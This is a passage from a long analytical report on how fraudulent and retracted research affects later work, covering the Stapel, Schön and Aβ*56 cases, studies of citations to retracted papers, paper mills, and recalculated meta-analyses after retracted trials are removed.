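The universities' decisions about the ten degrees are less clear. Neither the chairs' letter nor Univers mentions any student losing a degree, but both are short and neither addresses the question directly. *September 2002* (Garisto, 2022) records that Schön lost his doctorate, but he had committed the fraud himself. A student who honestly analysed invented data does not deserve the same penalty. The thesis is still unreliable, though, so a university that lets the degree stand has to warn readers which chapters contain the invented data.

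The committees did not trace what happened to other psychologists' studies that built on Stapel's effects. The universities had asked them which of his own publications were fraudulent and how the research culture around him had allowed it. This gap is large because other researchers had years to use his results. Univers dates the first confirmed fraud to 2004 and mentions strong suspicions about publications from as early as 1996. Tang found that about half of the later citations of one Stapel paper mention fraud or misconduct, which shows that many psychologists know about the case but not that anyone went back to the work published before 2011.

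That work is hard to judge because a fabricated experiment is not evidence for or against an effect. Stapel's effects might be real, but someone would have to run the experiments to find out. The committees recommended that psychologists replicate one another's work far more often than they had been, and that at least a few journals publish the results. Neither step would identify which existing studies had relied on his work.

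### Theses that contain fabricated data and theses that cite it

The ten Stapel theses themselves contain invented data, so any finding based on those data is worthless, even if the student's reasoning was sound.

If Hamadani had set out only to make P3HT superconduct, his thesis would instead have had sound data but no reason left for collecting them, like that of the imagined student who tested a drug on kidney cells. Presumably, far more theses only cite a fraudulent paper in passing. A single total for "theses affected by fraud" would count these together with ruined doctorates.

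Nobody seems to have published even a crude count of the doctoral theses that cite retracted papers. Teixeira da Silva, Dobránszki and Bornemann-Cimenti warn that citing retracted papers can mislead young academics. They report that a 2005 paper on visfatin, a substance that supposedly mimicked insulin, had collected 1,066 citations, 819 of them after its retraction. But these numbers come from the Web of Science, which mainly covers journals, and do not show how many doctoral students relied on the paper. To find out, someone would have to search the full text of theses in university repositories for retracted papers and then read the passages around each citation. The Stapel committees' count of ten theses does not answer the question, because it covers one supervisor's students and concerns theses that contain fabricated data, whether or not they cite a retracted paper.

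### The amyloid protein Aβ*56

The brains of people with Alzheimer's disease contain plaques made largely of a protein fragment called amyloid-β. According to the amyloid hypothesis, a build-up of this fragment starts the process that leads to dementia. In 2006 Sylvain Lesné, Karen Ashe and colleagues reported in *Nature* that they had found Aβ*56, an oligomer (a small cluster) of amyloid-β molecules, in the brains of older mice, and that injecting it into young rodents impaired their memory.

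*Nature* retracted the paper in July 2024. The retraction note describes signs of "excessive manipulation" in two figures, including splicing, duplication and the use of an eraser tool. Ashe and five other authors agreed with the retraction, but Lesné did not. Fraud is less firmly established here than in the other two cases. The University of Minnesota, where Lesné worked, closed its review of two of the images without finding misconduct, as *Science* reported in *Researchers plan to retract landmark Alzheimer's paper containing doctored images*. The university's statement did not mention several other figures that critics had questioned.

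The claim that the paper had misdirected Alzheimer's research spread in July 2022, after *Science* published an investigation into Lesné's images. BioSpace's *Scientific Community Questions Anti-Amyloid Theory* noted that about 2,300 other studies had cited the paper. Some reports suggested that the evidence for the whole amyloid hypothesis might be fraudulent, which the experts in Being Patient's *Hyperbole, Misinfo* rejected. Garisto wrote more cautiously that, if the allegations were true, Lesné's work could have helped misdirect "some" Alzheimer's research for years.

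The amyloid hypothesis and its early evidence are much older than the 2006 paper, so the sweeping version of the claim cannot be right. A timeline by NeurologyLive starts in 1984, when George Glenner and colleagues identified amyloid-β as a major component of the plaques. In 1991 geneticists linked an inherited form of Alzheimer's to mutations in the gene for the protein that amyloid-β comes from. John Hardy and colleagues introduced the hypothesis the following year.

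Several prominent Alzheimer's researchers argued that even the narrower claim was exaggerated. In *Letter from Leading Alz Researchers*, which the advocacy group UsAgainstAlzheimer's published, they wrote that scientists had tried and failed to replicate the findings on Aβ*56 and memory by 2008. One of the letter's authors was among those who tried. They said that the field then moved on and that the paper had "minimal, if any" influence on how the hypothesis developed.

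The paper's own authors provide the best evidence that the drugs are a separate matter. In a comment on the research site Alzforum, they divide amyloid oligomers into two types and say that current treatments target type 2, while their own laboratories concentrate on type 1, which they say includes Aβ*56. If that is correct, the companies that developed those treatments were not trying to remove Aβ*56. Leqembi, an approved drug that targets amyloid, modestly slows patients' decline but can cause serious or fatal swelling or bleeding in the brain. People disagree about whether the benefit is worth the risk, but the evidence for the benefit comes from patients and does not depend on the 2006 experiments.

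The paper may still have done harm. The letter implies that several groups spent time looking for an effect they could not find. The paper may also have made oligomers in general look more promising than they otherwise would have, which is hard to rule out and harder to measure. The researchers who signed the letter were defending their own field, and neither their word "minimal" nor the critics' claims are based on a calculation.

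The argument about one paper's influence doesn't necessarily apply to the rest of the amyloid literature. Ars Technica's *What's the deal with Alzheimer's disease and amyloid?* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the journal *Neurobiology of Aging* retracted a 2011 paper that blamed a form of amyloid-β for memory loss, and that journals have retracted several other amyloid studies in recent years. Each of these papers may have mattered little by itself, but their combined effect depends on whether they supported one another and how much independent evidence there was for the same points.

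Work on Aβ*56 continues. According to the Alzforum comment, its authors' laboratories regularly detect the oligomer in some mice of two strains, and they hope to develop antibodies against oligomers of this type. Their project is worthwhile if Aβ*56 exists and harms memory, even though the founding paper was bad, but otherwise it adds to the waste.

### Would the work have happened anyway?

The harm a fraud does to later research is the difference between what researchers did and what they would have done without it, and nobody can observe what they would have done. Adding up all the work that followed the fraud doesn't measure this harm, because some researchers would have run much the same project for other reasons, and others would have spent the money on a different idea that also failed.

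Natelson's search for the film depended on Schön, but his ordinary transistor work largely did not. Natelson held back while the project would have meant growing crystals as well, took it up when a plastic he could buy seemed to work, and then wrote to Schön for the recipe. However, he had already started moving into molecular electronics before the P3HT paper, he found organic materials attractive, and his group continued to work with them after the fraud was exposed. Counting the whole project as a loss caused by Schön would therefore greatly overstate the loss.

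Most amyloid research is less closely connected to the fraud. A laboratory that studied plaques and cited the 2006 paper in its introduction may have chosen the subject in the 1990s, before the paper appeared. A laboratory that set out to measure Aβ*56 in patients would have a much stronger claim that the fraud wasted its time. The harm is clearest for Stapel's ten doctoral students, whose theses contained fabricated data. No one can know what they would have found under another supervisor, but they certainly lost the chapters based on that data.

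The best evidence about everyone else would come from documents that researchers wrote before they knew of the fraud. A grant application has to explain why the work is worth doing. If no good reason remains once the fraudulent result is crossed out, the fraud was probably the reason for the project. If several other reasons remain, the applicant might well have gone ahead anyway. Fu and Schneider's keystone test leaves out a study's rationale, and this would apply the same idea to it. A thesis chapter that sets out the hypotheses could be used in the same way, as long as the student wrote it before the fraud was exposed.

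A study protocol can also show that fraud damaged a project that would have gone ahead anyway. Researchers usually base their sample size on the effect they expect, and the number of participants they need is inversely proportional to the square of that effect's size. If a fabricated study reports an effect twice as large as the real one, researchers who plan around it will recruit about a quarter of the participants they need and will probably miss the real effect.

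Grant proposals need careful reading, because applicants have reasons to mention a celebrated result even when their plans don't depend on it. It helps to compare a proposal with what the laboratory did. A group that changed direction just after the fraudulent paper came out, and stopped just after the exposure, was very likely building on the fraudulent result. Natelson's NSF proposal would be a good one to test this way, since he submitted it eight months after the P3HT paper and six months before the allegations reached him.

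Projects that were never started leave no such record. Laurence Eaves, a physicist at Nottingham, told Farrar that the Bell Labs group seemed to have a "magic touch" that put its research years ahead of the competition. A rival who believed that might reasonably have chosen another subject, much as other researchers may have avoided studying the kinds of patients Sato reported on. Statistical comparisons of whole research areas can detect some of this avoidance on average, but they cannot show whether it happened in a particular laboratory.

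Funding agencies may still have the applications for projects that people did propose, including those they rejected. Searching the NSF's files from 2001 and 2002 for proposals that relied on Schön's results would show how much of the "millions of dollars" anyone can document. No one seems to have published such a search for Schön, Stapel or Aβ*56.

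## What citation counts and citing sentences show

Citations are public, so researchers can count them for thousands of retracted papers at once. A grant application can show why one laboratory started a project, but somebody has to find it and read it. Citation counts measure harm poorly, but they are the only evidence of continued use that covers whole fields.

### How the studies are done

A citation study starts with a list of retracted papers, usually from PubMed or a dedicated retraction database, and matches it to an index of which papers cite which. The researcher must then decide which citing papers came late enough for their authors to have known about the retraction. Journals take months to publish a manuscript, so a citation that appears a few weeks after a retraction was almost certainly written before it.

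In *Continued use of retracted papers*, Tzu-Kun Hsiao and Jodi Schneider counted a citation as post-retraction only if it appeared after the calendar year of the retraction. They cite a median of 224 days from submission to publication in medical journals, with a maximum of nearly three years. Their rule gives a grace period of about eleven months for a paper retracted in January but only a few weeks for one retracted in December. Other researchers have used grace periods of one or six months, so totals from different studies are not directly comparable.

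Hsiao and Schneider began with 7,813 retracted papers in PubMed, which had received 169,434 citations. They needed full text to read the citing sentences, so they used the open-access articles in PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical papers. They found 48,134 citation contexts there, of which 13,252 came after the year of retraction.

They searched these contexts and the five sentences on either side for words beginning with "retract" or "withdr", and searched the contexts alone for the word "error". They also looked for papers that cited the retraction notice alongside the retracted paper. They checked the hits by hand and discarded 100 false ones, such as mentions of withdrawal symptoms. If one sentence in a paper acknowledged the retraction, they counted all of that paper's sentences about the retracted work as acknowledging it.

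That left 722 contexts, the often-quoted 5.4%. The true share is probably a little higher, because the search could have missed authors who called a paper fraudulent without using any of the search words.

Where a citation appears in a paper gives some idea of its purpose. Methods and results sections, where authors are more likely to use a paper than to mention it in passing, contained 18.7% of the citation contexts before retraction and 14.1% after. Hsiao and Schneider concluded that retraction did not change how authors cited the papers. Their conclusion seems about right, because the shift is small and they could not identify the section for more than a fifth of the contexts.

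### How the fame of a case affects the citing sentences

In 2008, a journal retracted a little-known falsified trial of omega-3 fatty acids in people with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lung condition. *Continued use of retracted papers* reports that only 5 of the 112 later citations examined mentioned the retraction, and three of those five were by people investigating the trial and its citations. Another 44 described the trial's methods or results without mentioning the retraction, which suggests that they were not citing it only in passing.

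Scott Reuben's case was much better known among anaesthetists, and about a quarter of the citations of his retracted papers mentioned the retraction. The rates below vary widely. Most of them come from earlier studies that Hsiao and Schneider collected.

| Retracted papers | Citations examined | Share noting the retraction |
|---|---:|---:|
| 265 papers in MEDLINE, a medical index | 4,917 | 4.1% |
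| The omega-3 trial | 112 | 4.5% |
| 81 dentistry papers | 685 | 5.4% |
| 47 radiation oncology papers | 407 | 6.6% |
| 46 psychology papers | 131 | 16.0% |
| 20 papers by Scott Reuben | 267 | 25.8% |
| One Covid-19 paper | 214 | 37.9% |
| Two Covid-19 papers | 200 | 47.5% |
| Andrew Wakefield's vaccine paper, 2011–2018 | 502 | 71.7% |

Even in Reuben's case, roughly three in four citations of his retracted papers did not warn readers that the papers had been retracted. His fraud had made international news, and checking for the papers would have been easy because they were all by one man.

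Wakefield's paper in *The Lancet* linked the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine to autism. The journal retracted part of it in 2004 and the rest in 2010. Between 2005 and 2010, 38.2% of 322 citations acknowledged a retraction. The share rose to 71.7% after the full retraction, when the paper was also getting a lot of publicity. Many authors now cite the paper to criticise it or to explain where the fear of vaccines came from.

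The other 142 citations between 2011 and 2018 did not acknowledge the retraction. Some of the citing authors may have criticised the paper on other grounds, and an author can also note a retraction but still use the finding. To separate these cases, researchers also judge the tone of the citing sentences. For one of the retracted Covid-19 papers, *Continued use of retracted papers* reports that 38% of the citations were negative, 30% positive and 32% neutral. For the psychology papers, 91% were positive.

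### Why the average misleads

The newest general figure comes from *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (Gracia, 2026). In October 2026, Gracia drew 400 papers at random from about 53,000 that journals had retracted at least two years earlier. OpenAlex, a free index of scholarly work, had records of 397. Of these, 212 (53%) were cited in at least one work published a year or more after the retraction. This lag is longer and more consistent than the calendar-year rule, though it will still include a few citing papers that spent a long time in review.

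The 397 papers received 2,210 of these late citations, an average of 5.6 each. But a single paper received 637 of them, more than a quarter. Without it, the average falls to 4.0. The median is 1, so at least half the papers received no more than one.

Hsiao and Schneider's much larger collection was similarly skewed. The mean number of post-retraction citations was 6.2 and the median was 2. Three-quarters of the papers had six or fewer, and one had 844. An average of about six therefore describes few of the papers. It also depends heavily on whether a sample includes one of the very heavily cited papers, which is why the 95% interval around Gracia's average runs from 3.2 to 9.4.

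The skew makes it risky to estimate damage by multiplying an average by the number of retractions. A large part of the total may be criticism if the most-cited papers are famous frauds like Wakefield's, but the total may understate the problem if they are obscure papers that a field keeps using. Gracia tried to find out which by having an AI model read a sample of 32 citations, but the model could confirm only 24, mainly because publishers' websites blocked it. None of the 24 mentioned the retraction, and 15 relied on the retracted paper's results. Gracia reports these as individual cases because the check fell short of the standard set in advance.

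Late citations look rarer when measured as a share of all citing papers. Mohasel Arjomandi (2026) found in *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?* that about one in 200 biomedical papers published between 2000 and 2023 cited a retracted paper after the year of its retraction. The rate was 0.47% for papers funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 0.48% for the others, so NIH funding made no practical difference.

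### Retraction does reduce citations

Most papers attract fewer citations as they age, so a count of citations after retraction does not by itself show whether retraction works. Researchers therefore use similar papers that are still in good standing to estimate how many citations the paper would have received without the retraction.

In *Governing knowledge in the scientific community*, Furman, Jensen and Murray (2012) compared citations to 677 biomedical papers retracted between 1972 and 2006 with citations to each paper's nearest neighbours. The Scholarly Kitchen (2012) noted that nearly all earlier studies had lacked such a control group. Furman and colleagues found an "immediate, severe, and long-lived decline" in citations to the retracted papers, of more than 60% relative to the controls.

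Mohasel Arjomandi recently repeated the exercise with 11,788 papers retracted between 2000 and 2021, comparing each with a paper from the same journal and year. In each of the five years before the retraction year, the retracted papers received about 1.3 times as many citations as the comparison papers. They received 0.66 times as many in the first year after retraction and 0.47 times in the second.

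The ratio of 0.47 understates the fall, because these papers started out with 1.3 times the controls' citations. Dividing 0.47 by 1.3 gives 0.36, so by the second year they received about 64% fewer citations than if they had kept that lead. This is very close to the earlier result, even though journals now retract far more papers and readers find them in different ways.

Retraction reduces citations to some papers more than others. Mohasel Arjomandi cites work by Memon and colleagues in which highly cited papers lost more citations after retraction. In *Continued use of retracted papers*, Candal-Pedreira and colleagues studied 304 papers retracted between 2014 and 2016 and found that citations fell only for those from the top quarter of journals. Retraction may therefore work best on papers that already get attention.

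An author who learns that a paper has been retracted will usually leave it out, and an omitted citation can't appear in a sample of citing sentences. Citations can therefore fall by nearly two-thirds even though hardly any of those that remain mention the retraction. Suppose a paper would have received 100 citations in its second year after retraction. On Mohasel Arjomandi's figures it receives about 36, and if 5.4% of those mention the retraction, that is about two citations. The 64 missing citations are evidence that the notice worked, and the 34 that don't mention the retraction come mostly from people it did not reach. The 5.4% is therefore not an estimate of how many researchers know about retractions.

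Sharma and Khurana cite a study by Cassai and colleagues that supports this explanation. In anaesthesiology and intensive care, 89% of authors who had cited a retracted paper said they did not know about the retraction. Authors have a reason to claim ignorance, so the true share may be lower, but probably few rely on papers they know to be bad.

### Losses to neighbouring research

Researchers who hear of a fraud may also avoid the whole subject, including sound work by people who had no part in the fraud.

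Azoulay, Furman and colleagues (2014), in *Retractions*, measured this for about 1,100 retractions in biomedicine. They found papers on similar subjects with a PubMed algorithm that compares keywords, which professional indexers assign without looking at the papers' reference lists. They then compared the resulting 60,000 related articles, all published before the relevant retraction, with 110,000 control articles from the same journals and periods.

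After a retraction, related articles lost about 6% of their citations on average, and the loss grew over time. It was largest for the articles closest in subject to the retracted paper. Related articles lost citations when the cause was fake data, errors or failed replications, but not when it was plagiarism or a publisher's mistake, which cast no doubt on the finding.

Each related article loses about 6% of its citations, roughly a tenth of the retracted paper's proportional loss. But each retraction had about 54 related articles, so together they seem to lose several times as many citations as the retracted paper. If all the papers started with similar numbers of citations, the related articles would together lose about 3.3 articles' worth, compared with roughly 0.6 for the retracted paper. The actual gap is somewhat smaller because retracted papers tend to start with more citations.

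Whether this is harmful depends on why researchers leave. If a fraud made a subject look more promising than it was, they are right to leave once they know better. If they leave because they fear for their own reputations, good questions go unstudied. Azoulay and colleagues found some evidence of this fear. Among retracted papers whose results were entirely invalid, related work lost many more citations after fraud than after honest error, even though the retracted findings were equally worthless in both cases. Scientists in industry, who presumably worry less about academic standing, reacted much less than university scientists.

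That evidence is suggestive but not decisive. After a fraud, people may reasonably suspect other papers by the same author or group, which they wouldn't do after an honest mistake such as a mislabelled bottle. Some of the extra loss could therefore be sensible caution. *The Career Effects of Scandal* (Azoulay, Bonatti and Krieger, 2015) found that a scientist's earlier, unretracted papers lose about 10% of their citations when one paper is retracted, and that result is ambiguous in a similar way.

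Fewer new articles also appeared in these fields after a retraction, relative to control fields, and NIH funding fell even more sharply. This is some of the best available evidence about projects that nobody started, though it covers only those that researchers avoided after an exposure.

### How far a false result travels indirectly

A retracted result can also spread when a later paper cites only a review that describes the result. Fu and Schneider call this pass-through support.

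Van der Vet and Nijveen looked for this kind of spread around the *Nature* paper on cell death that other groups could not reproduce. By March 2015, thirteen months after the retraction, 57 papers had cited it directly, and the network of direct and indirect citations contained 1,626 items. They searched the indirect citations by keyword for papers on the same subject, read ten, and found no sign that the retracted result had spread through them.

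Finding no case in ten papers does not rule out a fairly common problem. In a random sample of that size, it would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 26%. These papers were chosen for their relevant subject, which should have made a case easier to find and so strengthens the result somewhat. But thirteen months is barely long enough for someone to read a review, run a study and publish it.

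By the end of 2019, eleven years after the omega-3 trial's retraction, 148 works had cited it and another 2,542 had cited those. Investigators took 35 recent papers that described the trial's methods or results without mentioning the retraction, and read 152 of the works that cited those papers. Of these 152 works, 23 (15%) contained claims that seemed to come at least partly from the falsified trial. Eighteen of the 23 had taken the claim from the same review article.

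These two results are compatible, because if the true rate were 15%, a random sample of ten papers would contain no cases about one time in five. The 15% is also not a general rate, since the investigators chose the part of the network where spread was most likely. Together the two cases suggest that indirect spread happens but is uneven, and that a single review can account for most of it. The *Nature* paper is also an odd test, since its results may have been sound.

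Papers that cite retracted work appear more likely to be retracted themselves. Mohasel Arjomandi used a retraction database as it stood in October 2026 to find which of 10.5 million biomedical papers had cited work already retracted by January 2024. After that date, journals retracted 0.035% of the papers with no retracted reference and 0.27% of those with one. Among papers from the same journal and year, the odds of retraction were still about three times as high for those that cited retracted work.

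Sharma and Khurana found that when a retracted paper cited a plagiarised one, it had itself been retracted for plagiarism 46% of the time. Citing a plagiarised paper does not make a paper plagiarised, so much of this pattern probably has a common cause. More likely, the same people or the same careless journals produced both papers.

Journals also rarely retract the papers that would matter most for indirect spread. Of the papers in Mohasel Arjomandi's study that cited five or more retracted works, 70% were reviews, and journals later retracted only about 0.1% of those reviews. The rest are not necessarily unreliable, since a review may well hold up without a few of its references, but the low retraction rate is not evidence that anyone has checked them.

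### Papers linked to a suspected paper mill

Paper mills are businesses that sell manuscripts, or places on a manuscript's author list, to people who need publications. Their articles tend to form clusters in the citation network. Mohasel Arjomandi cites a study of 416 paper-mill articles retracted in 2022, of which about 42% cited, or were cited by, at least one other retracted paper.

*Tracing high-profile attention to questionable research* (McIntosh, August 2026) examines citations from outside the research literature to nearly 2,000 publications linked to the Pharmakon Neuroscience Network, an apparent scheme for selling authorship that became public in 2022. Policy documents cited 57 of the publications, clinical guidelines cited 12 and patents cited 480.

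The 12 publications in guidelines are only about 0.6% of the total, but they are the most worrying because a guideline can affect treatment directly. Whether they affected treatment depends on what each guideline used them for. The patent figure is large but harder to interpret, since patents often list earlier work without relying on it. For instance, four American patents listed the falsified omega-3 trial in their references but did not discuss it in the text.

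McIntosh writes that questionable research is as likely as other literature to shape policy and clinical guidance. The raw counts are not enough to establish this. Researchers would need to compare questionable papers with ordinary ones from the same journals and years, as they have done with retracted papers to measure the effect of retraction.

It is also unclear how many of the publications contain false results. Buying a place on an author list is dishonest, but the research itself may be ordinary, and some of the network's publications were reviews, which had no new data to invent. Retraction Watch's *Paper mill studies get cited by clinical guidelines, policy docs and more* (2026) states that each of the nearly 2,000 papers had at least one co-author who listed the network as an affiliation. That is hard to reconcile with a January 2026 search by McIntosh and two colleagues, which found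 only 140 publications that mentioned the network anywhere in their text. The larger set may include other work by the same people, which would weaken the grounds for suspecting any one paper.

Exposure seems to have done little harm to the authors' careers. McIntosh traced 278 of them and found that more than 90% continued to publish after 2022 and that 23% were linked to a grant. Some may have been junior researchers who did not understand what they had joined, so continued publication is not in itself a scandal.

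The January search was for *Beyond retractions*, a case study that shares its main title with the BMJ commentary on contaminated guidelines. The case study covered 120 of the network's papers, spread over 56 journals, most of them from established publishers. The papers had received 7,042 citations, and all but five had been cited. More than three years after the network became public, journals had retracted only three of its articles, so a citation study that began with a list of retractions would have missed nearly all of them.

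## What happens to meta-analyses when retracted trials are removed

Researchers can test how a retracted study affected a meta-analysis by removing the study and repeating the calculation, as Marret's team did for Scott Reuben's trials. This shows whether the study changed the conclusion, which a citation count cannot show. Three groups have since done this for retracted studies by many different people. One group concluded that retracted trials have a "substantial" effect on medical evidence, and another that the effect is "modest". These two groups disagree less than those words suggest, because they counted different things as a change.

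### How one trial moves a pooled estimate

Reviewers usually combine trials by inverse-variance weighting. Each trial's weight is one divided by the square of its standard error, which measures how uncertain its result is. A trial with half the standard error of another therefore gets four times the weight. For risk ratios, reviewers use the natural logarithm of the ratio. On that scale, a ratio of 1, which means no effect, becomes 0, and halving a risk is as far from 0 as doubling it.

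Suppose three honest trials have tested a drug that does nothing, and a fabricator then publishes a fourth.

| Trial | Log risk ratio | Risk ratio | Standard error | Weight |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Honest A | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 25 |
| Honest B | −0.05 | 0.95 | 0.25 | 16 |
| Honest C | 0.05 | 1.05 | 0.20 | 25 |
| Fabricated | −0.60 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 44.4 |

The pooled log risk ratio for the genuine trials is their weighted average, (25 × 0.00 + 16 × −0.05 + 25 × 0.05) ÷ 66, or 0.007. Its standard error is one divided by the square root of the total weight, or 0.123, and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side. Converting back from logarithms gives a risk ratio of 1.01, with an interval of 0.79 to 1.28.

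Adding the fabricated trial, which has 40% of the total weight, changes the risk ratio to 0.79 (0.65 to 0.95). This is an apparent 21% reduction in risk, and none of the genuine trials showed a reduction close to that size.

A fabricator can choose the standard error as well as the effect. If deaths are rare and the two groups are the same size, about 70 invented deaths among treated patients and 125 among untreated patients would produce both numbers in the table. A real trial might need 5,000 patients to observe that many deaths.

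The same fake trial distorts a larger body of evidence much less. If the honest trials had the same average but a total weight of 440, the fake trial would have only 9% of the weight, and the pooled risk ratio would be 0.95 (0.87 to 1.04).

In both cases, including the fake trial shifts the pooled log risk ratio by the trial's share of the weight multiplied by the difference between its result and the average of the genuine trials. The shift is 0.40 × −0.61 in the small meta-analysis and 0.09 × −0.61 in the large one. A small fake trial with an extreme result can therefore move the estimate as far as a larger one with a milder result.

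Many reviewers use a random-effects model, which allows the true effect to vary between trials. It adds an estimate of that variation to the square of each trial's standard error, so when trials disagree, their weights become more equal and the interval widens. With a common version of this model, the fake trial's share of the weight in the small meta-analysis falls to 29%, and the result, 0.84 (0.59 to 1.19), is no longer significant. This protection is limited because a fabricator can invent a less extreme result, or several trials that agree with one another.

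### VITALITY Study I

The largest recalculation is VITALITY Study I, which Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025) report in *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*. They took 1,330 randomised trials in humans that journals had retracted for any reason by November 2024. Among 82,398 citations of these trials, they found 847 systematic reviews that had pooled at least one.

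Sixty trained students, working in two independent groups, copied the data from the reviews. The team then tried to reproduce each published result to within 0.01, removed the retracted trials and reran the analysis. They managed this for 3,902 of the 4,095 eligible meta-analyses, which came from 807 of the reviews.

| Change after removing the retracted trials | Share of meta-analyses | 95% confidence interval |
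|---|---:|---:|
| Direction of the effect | 8.4% | 6.8% to 10.1% |
| Statistical significance | 16.0% | 14.2% to 17.9% |
| Both direction and significance | 3.9% | 2.5% to 5.2% |
| Either direction or significance | 20.6% | 18.5% to 22.8% |
| Size of the effect, by more than half | 15.7% | 13.5% to 17.9% |

These percentages are adjusted for overlap, because one trial can appear in many meta-analyses and one review can contain many meta-analyses. The raw percentages are slightly higher. For example, significance changed in 692 of the 3,902 meta-analyses, or 17.7%.

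Roughly four in five meta-analyses therefore kept both the direction and the statistical significance of their results. Most contained little retracted data, as about 85% included only one retracted trial, and retracted trials typically made up a sixth of the trials pooled.

The results of small meta-analyses were the most likely to change direction when retracted trials were removed. The odds were 2.63 times as high for meta-analyses of 10 studies as for those of 20 or more (interval 1.29 to 5.38). Results about a treatment's harms changed direction more often than results about its benefits (11.6% against 8.0%). Xu and colleagues attribute this to side effects being rarer than benefits and reported in fewer trials.

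The 3.9% may overstate how often the answer reversed. In 205 of the 4,095 meta-analyses, journals had retracted every trial, so removing them left nothing to pool. Xu and colleagues appear to count this as a change in both direction and significance. One of their examples of a substantially affected result compares droperidol, an anti-nausea drug, with a placebo. The pooled risk ratio for dizziness was 1.01 (0.40 to 2.54), which was not significant, and all eight trials had been retracted. Both direction and significance changed in 218 meta-analyses, but in most of these the evidence may have disappeared without the answer reversing. Losing all the evidence on a side effect is still serious, but it is a different problem from having believed the opposite of the truth.

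Xu and colleagues also write that a retracted trial contaminates about three systematic reviews on average, but that average covers only the 312 trials that appeared in a pooled analysis. Three-quarters of the 1,330 retracted trials appeared in none, and dividing the 847 reviews by all the trials gives about 0.6 reviews per trial.

*Retracted Randomized Clinical Trials From Superretractors and Top-Cited Scientists With Multiple Retractions* traces 290 of the 1,330 retracted trials in the sample (22%) to six people, including Yoshitaka Fujii with 121 trials, Joachim Boldt with 119 and Yoshihiro Sato with 30. An earlier version, *Retracted randomized trials attributed to super-retractors and top-cited scientists with multiple retractions*, gives the median time from publication to retraction as 5,111 days, or 14 years, for trials by the most-retracted authors and 482 days for the rest. Trials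 in the first group had a median of 21 citations, compared with 5 for the rest. Trials that remained unretracted for 14 years had far longer to get into reviews, so these six people probably account for more than 22% of the altered results.

### Why the estimates differ

Two smaller studies seem more reassuring. *Inclusion of Retracted Studies in Systematic Reviews and Meta-Analyses of Interventions* (Graña Possamai, Cabanac and colleagues, 2025) covered only reviews in the 25 leading general medical journals. The researchers found 50 reviews and recalculated 166 meta-analyses, according to a summary by CRESS, the French research centre whose methods team ran the study.

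In *What difference might retractions make?*, Fanelli, Wong and Moher (2021) examined 229 meta-analyses from 2013 to 2016 that had cited a retracted paper. They recalculated the 50 that had usable data and included a retracted study in their pooled result. On average, the effect with the retracted study was 98.6% of the effect without it, so retracted studies did not generally exaggerate the pooled effect. However, this ratio ranged from about 48% to 270% across individual meta-analyses, and large changes in opposite directions cancel out in an average.

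| Study | Meta-analyses recalculated | Significance changed | Effect changed by half or more | New estimate inside the original interval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Xu and colleagues | 3,902 | 16.0% | 15.7% | not reported |
| Graña Possamai and colleagues, from CRESS | 166 | 11% | 19% | 96% |
| Fanelli and colleagues | 50 | not reported | not reported | 96% |

The 96% comes from a lenient test, so it is not strong evidence that retractions rarely matter. Cockayne's vitamin K review would pass the test because removing Sato's trials left the odds ratio well inside the original confidence interval, even though the new interval was wide enough to include real harm.

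A change in statistical significance is an unreliable sign that a retracted trial had distorted a meta-analysis, because removing a sound trial can cause the same change. Suppose four honest trials each find a log risk ratio of −0.20 with a standard error of 0.19. Together they give a risk ratio of 0.82 (95% confidence interval 0.68 to 0.99). Removing any one of them leaves the risk ratio at 0.82 but widens the interval to 0.66 to 1.02, so the result is no longer statistically significant.

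Ben Mol, who investigates suspect trials in women's health, responded to the VITALITY study on the website of The BMJ, which published it. He wrote that a 16% change in significance might be expected simply because fewer trials remain, and that the changes in direction and size worried him much more. Xu's team did not check how often significance would change if sound trials of similar weight were removed from the same meta-analyses instead. That comparison is needed to separate the effect of bad data from the effect of having less data.

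Measuring changes in effect size also has a weakness, because when two treatments barely differ, the difference can double without mattering to any patient. Reviews in the leading journals did no better than the rest by this measure, so it is hard to argue that they are better protected.

The teams also chose different meta-analyses from each review. Fanelli's team recalculated only the first one that included the retracted study. Xu's team recalculated all of them and treated each subgroup analysis as a separate meta-analysis. A review's first analysis usually covers its main outcome and pools the most trials. Subgroup analyses pool fewer, so Xu's approach was bound to include more fragile results.

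Chance could explain some of the remaining difference. Even if the 166 meta-analyses were independent, the 95% interval around 11% would run from about 7% to 17%, which includes Xu's figure. Fanelli's 96% comes from 48 of 50 meta-analyses, which is compatible with a true exception rate of up to about 14%.

According to the CRESS summary, retracted studies had led to incorrect results in 68% of the 50 reviews' abstracts, but removing those studies would have changed the findings in a clinically meaningful way in only seven reviews (14%). The second figure is the best guide to clinical importance and is closer to what a doctor would want to know than a count of P values. However, it depends on a judgment about what is clinically meaningful, and seven is a small number.

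### Retraction for any reason and retraction for fraud

These percentages include the effect of removing trials that were retracted for reasons other than fraud. Xu's team classed 942 of the 1,330 retractions (71%) as data-related, a label that can cover honest errors as well as fabrication. Journals retracted the rest for other reasons. Removing a trial that lacked ethical approval but had real data takes real patients out of the estimate, so any resulting change comes from lost information.

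Removing a fraudulent trial from a meta-analysis may also leave the estimate unchanged, if the fabricator guessed the effect correctly. But while the trial is included, its invented patients make the confidence interval narrower than it should be.

Fanelli and colleagues found that pooled effects averaged 107% of their corrected size when the retraction concerned data, methods or results, and 91% when it had another cause, such as plagiarism. That pattern makes sense if people who falsify results usually want impressive ones. But the difference shrank by more than half and was no longer statistically significant when the team left out two extreme values, so the evidence for it is weak.

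VITALITY appears to contradict even this hint, as it reports almost the same rates of change for both kinds. Significance changed in 15.7% of meta-analyses affected by data-related retractions and in 16.0% of the others. However, the three percentages for the others, and their confidence intervals, are identical to those the paper gives for benefit outcomes. The benefit group is more than three times as large and should have narrower intervals, so this looks like a copying error. The comparison is best ignored until someone checks it.

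### Reviewers who could have known

Of the 847 reviews in VITALITY, 324 (38.3%) were published after a journal had retracted at least one of the trials they pooled. Except for those already in press when the retraction notice came out, these reviews could have excluded the retracted trial. The other 523 were published before any of their trials had been retracted.

The proportion was lower in the leading journals, where 26% of reviews came out after the retraction. It was much higher in Fanelli's sample, where 156 of the 229 meta-analyses (68%) cited a paper that had been retracted at least a year earlier. One reason is that Fanelli's list of retractions ended in December 2016, so studies in a 2015 meta-analysis had little time to be retracted after it came out. Xu's list covered nearly a decade after a review from the same year.

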